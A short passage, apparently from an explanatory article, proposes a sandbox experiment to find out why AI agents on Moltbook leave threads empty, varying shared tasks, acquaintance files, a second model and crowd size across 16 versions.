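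If these agents rarely answered each other, the files and the default scaffold would be enough to produce Moltbook's empty threads. If they formed lasting pairs, the empty threads would more likely come from things the sandbox left out, such as the size of the crowd, the owners and the scripted accounts. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, for example by adding a shared task, a file of acquaintances, a second model or several thousand more agents. Testing every combination of these four changes would take 16 versions, or 160 runs at ten runs each. Alisch and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for their simulations, so a full set would be expensive, but the first version alone would narrow down the causes.
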